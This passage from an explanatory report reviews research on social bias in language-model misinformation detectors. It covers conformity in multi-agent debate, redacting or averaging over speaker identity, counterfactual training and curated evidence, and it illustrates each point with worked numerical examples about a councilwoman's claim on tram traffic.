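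Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 0.1. At a temperature of 2, 52.5 percent of the agents choose the favoured option in the first round, and the share settles at 55 percent. At a temperature of 0.5, the share rises from 60 percent in the first round to 77, then 93, and settles near 99. A weak lean grows into near-unanimity when *c* / *T* is above about 1 and stays weak below that, though the transition is gradual in groups of the size used for debates.

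Okawa tested this on four tasks. Two had no correct answer, so any consensus was bias. In one, agents chose between the letters "O" and "I"; in the other, they divided stereotyped tasks between a woman and a man, using scenarios from Borah and Mihalcea. The other two tasks were realistic. Agents built share portfolios, where they might favour American companies, or judged which of two chatbot answers was better, where they might favour their own model's answers. At temperatures below 0.5, groups in the realistic tasks reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds, and both portfolio returns and judging accuracy fell.

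Low temperature can exaggerate a bias even without a debate, and in the example this accounts for the rise from 52.5 to 60 percent in the first round. The rest of the increase comes from the agents influencing each other, and Okawa's groups did become more biased between rounds. Raising the temperature isn't an attractive remedy for a detector because it would make single verdicts less stable.

Mixing models is more promising. Models differ in how large a majority it takes to change their answers, and they may be biased in different directions, so a small majority that changes one model's answer can fail to change another's. Okawa varied how strongly the agents leaned towards one option. Groups of three copies of one model ended with averages between −0.7 and 0.5, while a group of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Mixing temperatures also reduced bias in the portfolio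 and judging tasks.

In the two artificial tasks, the agents saw only each other's choices, not the reasons for them. Evidence would add another influence to the formula. If the traffic counts led most of the agents to the right verdict, conformity would help by correcting the few that were wrong. Conformity is most dangerous for claims on which there is little evidence and the agents share a prejudice.

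Agents conform partly because they know which answer is their own. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how often an agent that disagreed with another adopted the other's answer and how often it kept its own. All the agents were copies of one model, so neither answer deserved more trust. On a general knowledge test, Qwen2.5 32B adopted the other agent's answer 60.8 percentage points more often than it kept its own. When the prompt no longer showed which answer was the agent's own, the difference fell to 2.4 points. Most models adopted the other answer too often, but Mistral 7B kept its own too often on mathematics problems.

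### Teams whose bias fell

Discussion doesn't always make a group less fair. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had teams of three different models predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 or whether a person was a credit risk. The teams talked for up to five rounds in one of two formats. The next table gives the difference in accuracy between predictions about men and predictions about women, in percentage points, for three of the teams that predicted income.

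| Team | Members alone | Team, first format | Team, second format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first team was less fair than any of its members, while the second was fairer than all of its own. The third matched its fairest member in one format. The income test covered 488 people, so a handful of answers can change a result by two or three points, which makes individual results like these weak evidence.

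Across all 20 teams, debate typically reduced the accuracy gap slightly, with a median change from a member working alone of −3 percent for income and −8 percent for credit. But in the worst 5 percent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 percent for income and 45 percent for credit. The largest increases in the false positive gap were more than sixfold, but these can exaggerate the harm because they depend on which member the team is compared with. In one team, the gap was 1.5 points for GPT-4.1 Nano alone, 12.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and 11.3 after discussion. The team's gap was over seven times Nano's but slightly below Gemini's, so the team had moved toward its most biased member rather than developing a new bias.

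Madigan and colleagues conclude that developers have to test a team of agents as a whole, because the members' scores don't predict the team's score. The same probably holds for fact-checking teams, although predicting a person's income from a profile is very different from checking a claim against evidence.

### Same and mixed personas

Borah and colleagues studied misinformation by having pairs of agents discuss rumours. In some pairs, both agents had the same persona, such as rural, and in others they had opposite personas, such as rural and urban.

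In the published results, averaged over three models and six personas, accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points in matching pairs of agents and 7.2 points in mixed pairs after the agents read human arguments. After they read arguments written by a model, accuracy rose by 11.7 points in matching pairs and 12.4 points in mixed pairs. Borah and colleagues see this as an echo chamber, in which like-minded agents reinforce each other's false beliefs.

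The evidence for that is thin. Only 116 rumours met the researchers' criteria, so the first difference amounts to about three rumours and the second to less than one. The pattern also varied between models. With Llama 3 70B, female agents lost 22 points when paired with a male agent and only 8 when paired with another female agent. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, so those in a mixed pair differed only in their prompts and shared gaps in knowledge that two different models might not. The design also can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the arguments, because both came between the first and last verdicts.

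### A safer debate about the tram claim

The experiments suggest how a developer might set up a team of agents to check the councilwoman's claim. Each agent would first read the traffic counts and record a verdict. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (2026) reports that a similar separation, in which agents commit to the evidence before anyone weighs the transcript, protects debates about web information against social bias. Each agent would then see only some of the others' arguments, without names or personas. The agents would run on different models, and none would have to defend a social group. A team made up of copies of one model, run at low temperature, that all read each other's arguments and compete on behalf of social groups would combine most of the conditions under which bias grew.

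Published fact-checking experiments have used hardly any of these measures, except that ED2D's agents looked up evidence. In fact-checking, a structured debate with search can be more accurate than a single answer, but a Tribunal did no better than a vote that used a similar amount of compute. These results don't show whether debate makes a detector more or less likely to disbelieve a true claim because of who made it. The studies that measured stereotypes gave the agents no evidence to examine.

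Researchers could easily test whether discussion among agents widens the gap between verdicts for women and men. They could give the agents several hundred counterfactual pairs that differ in the speaker's gender, and save every agent's verdict before and after the discussion. Taking a majority vote of the first verdicts requires no extra model runs. If the gap is wider in the final verdicts than in that vote, the discussion widened it.

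## Hiding the cue, averaging over it, or supplying evidence

Reflection, voting and debate are meant to limit the influence of the speaker's identity, but they usually leave it in the prompt. A developer can instead remove the identity before the model judges the claim, or have the model judge the claim under several identities and combine the verdicts. The developer can also supply evidence strong enough to outweigh the speaker's identity.

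### Hiding the cue

For the tram claim, a program would replace "councilwoman" with "council member", change "she" to "they", and delete the names of the speaker and the site. The model then receives the same prompt whether a woman or a man made the claim, so its probability of answering "false" is the same. Two runs can still disagree, but only through random variation. When Germani and Spitale hid the author, agreement between models was also high, averaging above 90 percent.

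Asking a model to ignore the cue differs from hiding it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset. Each scenario requires a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the model's answer when the scenario mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in logits (the log of the odds of "yes"). A distance of 1.34 could move a 50 percent chance of "yes" to 79 percent.

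| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Judge a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, although the differences between groups mostly shrank and were no longer significant with the redacted copy. The models changed their answers for everyone, often towards "yes". A misinformation detector could similarly treat men and women alike while accepting more false claims from both. Some of the shift away from the blind answers may have nothing to do with race or gender, because any added instruction can change an answer and the experiment had no irrelevant instruction for comparison.

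Consulting a separate copy of the model worked better. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer that a fresh copy had produced from a properly redacted prompt. The models usually adopted it, and no significant racial or gender bias remained. They were less reliable when they had to redact the prompt and consult the copy themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24 percent of cases, and a third of the prompts it wrote still contained gendered pronouns. Qwen consulted a copy in 30 percent of cases, and 78 percent of its prompts still contained gendered pronouns.

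A developer should therefore have a separate program redact the prompt and treat the blind verdict as final. In another experiment, the models judged disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1 accepted the blind copy's answer 83 percent of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76 percent when it didn't. A detector that learned the speaker's identity after the blind verdict could override that verdict just as selectively.

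### What hiding costs

Some claims can't be understood without knowing who said them. One statement in the data of Chalehchaleh and colleagues reads "Everything I have said (on the campaign trail) has been factually accurate." A system could use the speaker's name to search for evidence and hide the name from the model that gives the verdict, but it would also have to redact the name from the documents it found. When DeVerna and colleagues searched their database with the speaker's name in the query, the matching fact-check was among the top three results 96 percent of the time. They didn't report results for queries without the name, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

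Hiding a publisher can also discard evidence. Suppose half of all claims come from a site whose reports are true nine times in ten, and half from a site whose reports are true three times in ten. A detector with no other evidence can accept everything from the reliable site, reject everything from the unreliable one, and be right 80 percent of the time. Without the site's name, its best policy is to accept everything, which is right only 60 percent of the time. Replacing the name with the site's record ("nine of its last ten reports proved true") would preserve this evidence without revealing the owner's nationality. The model also wouldn't need to recall the record, which Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the models they tested did imperfectly.

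The text left after redaction may still identify the speaker. "Governor of Ohio as of Jan. 10, 2011" contains no name or pronoun but describes only one person. Chalehchaleh and colleagues had to exclude under 6 percent of their speakers' entries because they were identifiable in this way or could not be worded neutrally, so redaction may work well for short political statements. Longer texts contain more clues. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that removing names, pronouns, titles and colleges from application materials left some information about race and gender. Redaction also changed the ratio between groups' selection rates relatively little. Either the models had made little use of the obvious markers, or they inferred much the same information from the remaining text.

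Tone is harder to remove from a text than a name, because if reporters write that women "boast" and men "announce", deleting "she" leaves the verb. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much a detector can come to depend on tone. They trained detectors on data in which negative texts were mostly false and positive ones mostly true, then reversed the pattern in the test. DeBERTa, a small language model, was 31.0 percent accurate on Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, compared with 89.7 percent after training on a random sample. The result shows that a detector can learn to judge whether a text is true by its tone, although the pattern rarely reverses so completely in real data.

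Wan and colleagues made trained detectors more robust by adding paraphrases, factual summaries and versions with neutral sentiment to their training data. Rewriting an article just before judging it is riskier because the new version can lose details that made the article credible, as Lai's experiment with entertainment news showed.

### Averaging over the cue

Averaging keeps the cue but gives the model every version of it. For two versions, Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use

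*P* = ½(*P*ᵥ + *P*ₘ)

where, for a detector, *P*ᵥ is the probability of "false" with a woman as the speaker and *P*ₘ the probability with a man.

Suppose traffic had fallen by exactly a fifth, so that the tram claim is true. A detector gives "false" a probability of 0.62 when the speaker is a councilwoman and 0.46 when the speaker is a councilman. If it labels a claim false whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, it rejects hers and accepts his. A system that always runs both versions and averages the probabilities gets 0.54 whoever spoke, so its verdict can't depend on the stated gender. But that verdict is "false", so the system now wrongly rejects the councilman's claim as well.

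Averaging moves each probability by half the difference between the versions, here 0.08. The correction is modest when the difference is small, but one badly distorted answer can distort the average. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement on Taiwan was 85 percent when the statement came from "a person" and zero when it came from "a person from China". Averaging these gives 42.5 percent for everyone, while hiding the nationality would leave the answer near 85.

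Some detectors return only a label, so two versions of a claim can produce a tie. Adding a third version with a neutral title allows a majority vote. Chalehchaleh and colleagues published four false claims on which GPT-4.1 Mini's verdict changed with the title. The model was right under two of the three titles each time, so a majority vote would have been right on all four. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but they have verdicts for all three versions of 8,243 statements and could test voting on the whole set.

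### The price of extra versions

Running two versions takes twice as many calls as a single verdict, the same as running one version twice. Repeated runs reduce random variation but can preserve or widen a directional bias. Suppose a detector labels a claim false 40 percent of the time when the speaker is a woman, 30 percent when the speaker is a man and 35 percent when gender is unstated. The table compares two ways to use fifteen calls, each decided by majority vote.

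| Fifteen calls | "False" for a woman | "False" for a man |
|---|---|---|
| All with the speaker's actual gender | 21% | 5% |
| Five for each version | 11% | 11% |

Mixing the versions removes the gap and still cancels much of the noise. But the developer has to know which cue to vary, and the number of versions multiplies with each cue added. Four races and two genders need eight versions, and adding three nationalities makes 24. A developer who hides all three cues needs only one verdict, but has to redact the text.

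Writing the versions can also be hard. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, point out that swapping words from a list ignores grammar and context, and misses subtle references to identity. They used language models to write more natural versions. Chalehchaleh and colleagues also used a model, but then corrected many of its job titles by hand, which a detector working in real time couldn't do. Some claims have no valid second version. If a councilwoman says "I am the first woman to lead this council", a version about a man would make a different claim.

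### Indirect cues after averaging

Averaging over job titles leaves indirect cues in place, because both versions of the tram article would still contain "boasted". The idea behind averaging is stricter. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different group. Changing only the job title doesn't reproduce that world, because the reporter might also have chosen a different verb in it.

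Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge this limit, and prove that averaging makes predictions independent of the group only if the other inputs are unrelated to the group. In their experiments on tables of data about income, reoffending and credit, averaging reduced the gap in positive predictions by up to 38 percent and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. Most of the gap remained even in the best case, though some of it may reflect real differences in outcomes between the groups.

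Full counterfactual fairness can also reduce accuracy. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses the smallest loss needed to achieve it. For a misinformation detector, this loss should be small when the evidence settles the claim, because the speaker's gender then adds no information about whether the claim is true.

### Training on altered text

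Training on several versions of each text can teach a model to ignore a cue, and the model then needs only one call per claim. Russo, Merenda and colleagues (2025) did this for misinformation detection in *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection*. They found strong gender and geographical biases in existing datasets, altered the demographic markers in the text, and fine-tuned smaller language models on the result. They report that these models were fairer. Chalehchaleh and colleagues describe the method as gender-perturbed fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, two small models that developers often train as classifiers.

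*Towards Fairer NLP Models* (Sobhani and Delany, 2024) reports results for a similar method, but only for hate speech. A BERT classifier initially recognised offensive tweets about women 9.3 percentage points more often than offensive tweets about men. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every training text reduced the gap to 7.2 points. Adding swapped copies only of texts that clearly mentioned a man or a woman reduced it to 3.9 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a second dataset, the gap started at only 2 points, and neither method reduced it.

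They also measured bias in fake-news classifiers but didn't try to correct it. On one dataset, BERT caught fake headlines about men 4.7 points more often than fake headlines about women. On another, the gaps were about one point or less. These figures concern the people in the headlines, so they don't show how the classifiers would treat male and female speakers.

Adding altered copies of the training text may reduce bias more than hiding the cue. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise people's professions from their biographies. Adding versions with the opposite gender narrowed the gap between men and women more than deleting pronouns and other obvious markers. For toxic comments, however, *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) had success both with hiding identity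 words and with penalising the classifier during training when it scored two versions of the same comment differently. The best method probably depends on how much the rest of the text reveals about the person's gender or identity.

### Supplying evidence

None of these methods gives a model evidence such as the city's traffic counts. DeVerna and colleagues tested the effect of evidence by giving models six summaries of PolitiFact articles for each claim, drawn from a database of 24,451. The table shows macro F1 scores across PolitiFact's six labels.

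| Model | Memory | Web search | Curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | not tested | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Across all models and settings, the summaries raised scores by an average of 233 percent. Reasoning made little difference once a model had the summaries. Combining the summaries with web search raised GPT-4o's score to 0.92, but GPT-4o mini scored 0.81 with both, lower than with the summaries alone.

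Because the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, these scores overstate how much evidence would help a model judge a new claim. Quelle and Bovet (2023), in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, set a harder test by excluding PolitiFact's pages from the search results. According to DeVerna and colleagues, search improved true-or-false verdicts in that study, but accuracy on the six-label scale ranged from 0 to 86 percent.

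The models also often chose a verdict when the evidence was missing, instead of answering "not enough information". The search failed to find the matching summary for about 3 percent of claims, and for these the models could rely only on memory, the wording of the claim and the speaker's name, which was in every prompt.

### Does evidence narrow the gap between groups?

DeVerna and colleagues reported results by label and by year but not by the speaker's gender, race or party, so their study doesn't answer this question. Higher accuracy limits how large a gap can be, but a serious gap is still possible. With web search and summaries, GPT-4o correctly labelled 95 percent of the claims that PolitiFact had rated "true". If women had made a quarter of those claims and every error had fallen on them, the model would have mislabelled 20 percent of their true claims and none of the men's, which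 is the largest gap that average allows. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami (2025), in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, argue more generally that a detector can score well overall while its errors fall on particular groups or subjects.

Strong evidence should reduce a cue's influence on any single claim, just as a good document nearly erased the difference between two publishers' records in the earlier example. But evidence may be easier to find for some groups. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 30 percent of true claims when it has no evidence and 5 percent when it has some, regardless of who is speaking. If it finds evidence for 90 percent of men's true claims and 60 percent of women's, it will reject 7.5 percent of the men's and 15 percent of the women's. The evidence lowers the error rate for both groups but creates a gap between them.

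The evidence can itself be slanted. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's summary of the DeVerna study, notes that nearly 99 percent of the sources the models cited were rated generally credible. As a group, though, the sources leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Nobody has shown that this slant changed verdicts on one party's claims, and one-sided searches barely changed the totals in Bakke and Heggelund's experiment.

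DeVerna and colleagues have published their data, which cover 4,759 speakers and other sources. Researchers could sort the existing verdicts by the speaker's gender or party and compare false positives with and without evidence. To isolate the effect of the name, they would also need to swap it while keeping the documents fixed. Repeating the search with the new name would then show whether different documents widen the gap.

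An experiment with human readers suggests that supplying evidence may only partly reduce bias. *Fact-Checking Impacts Social Perception but is Prey to Gender and Racial Discrimination* copied PolitiFact's interface and varied the race and gender of the person making a claim. Participants saw either a simple rating or a full analysis, then judged the speaker's morality and competence. They still showed racial and gender bias when they saw fact-checks, although fuller information reduced some of it.
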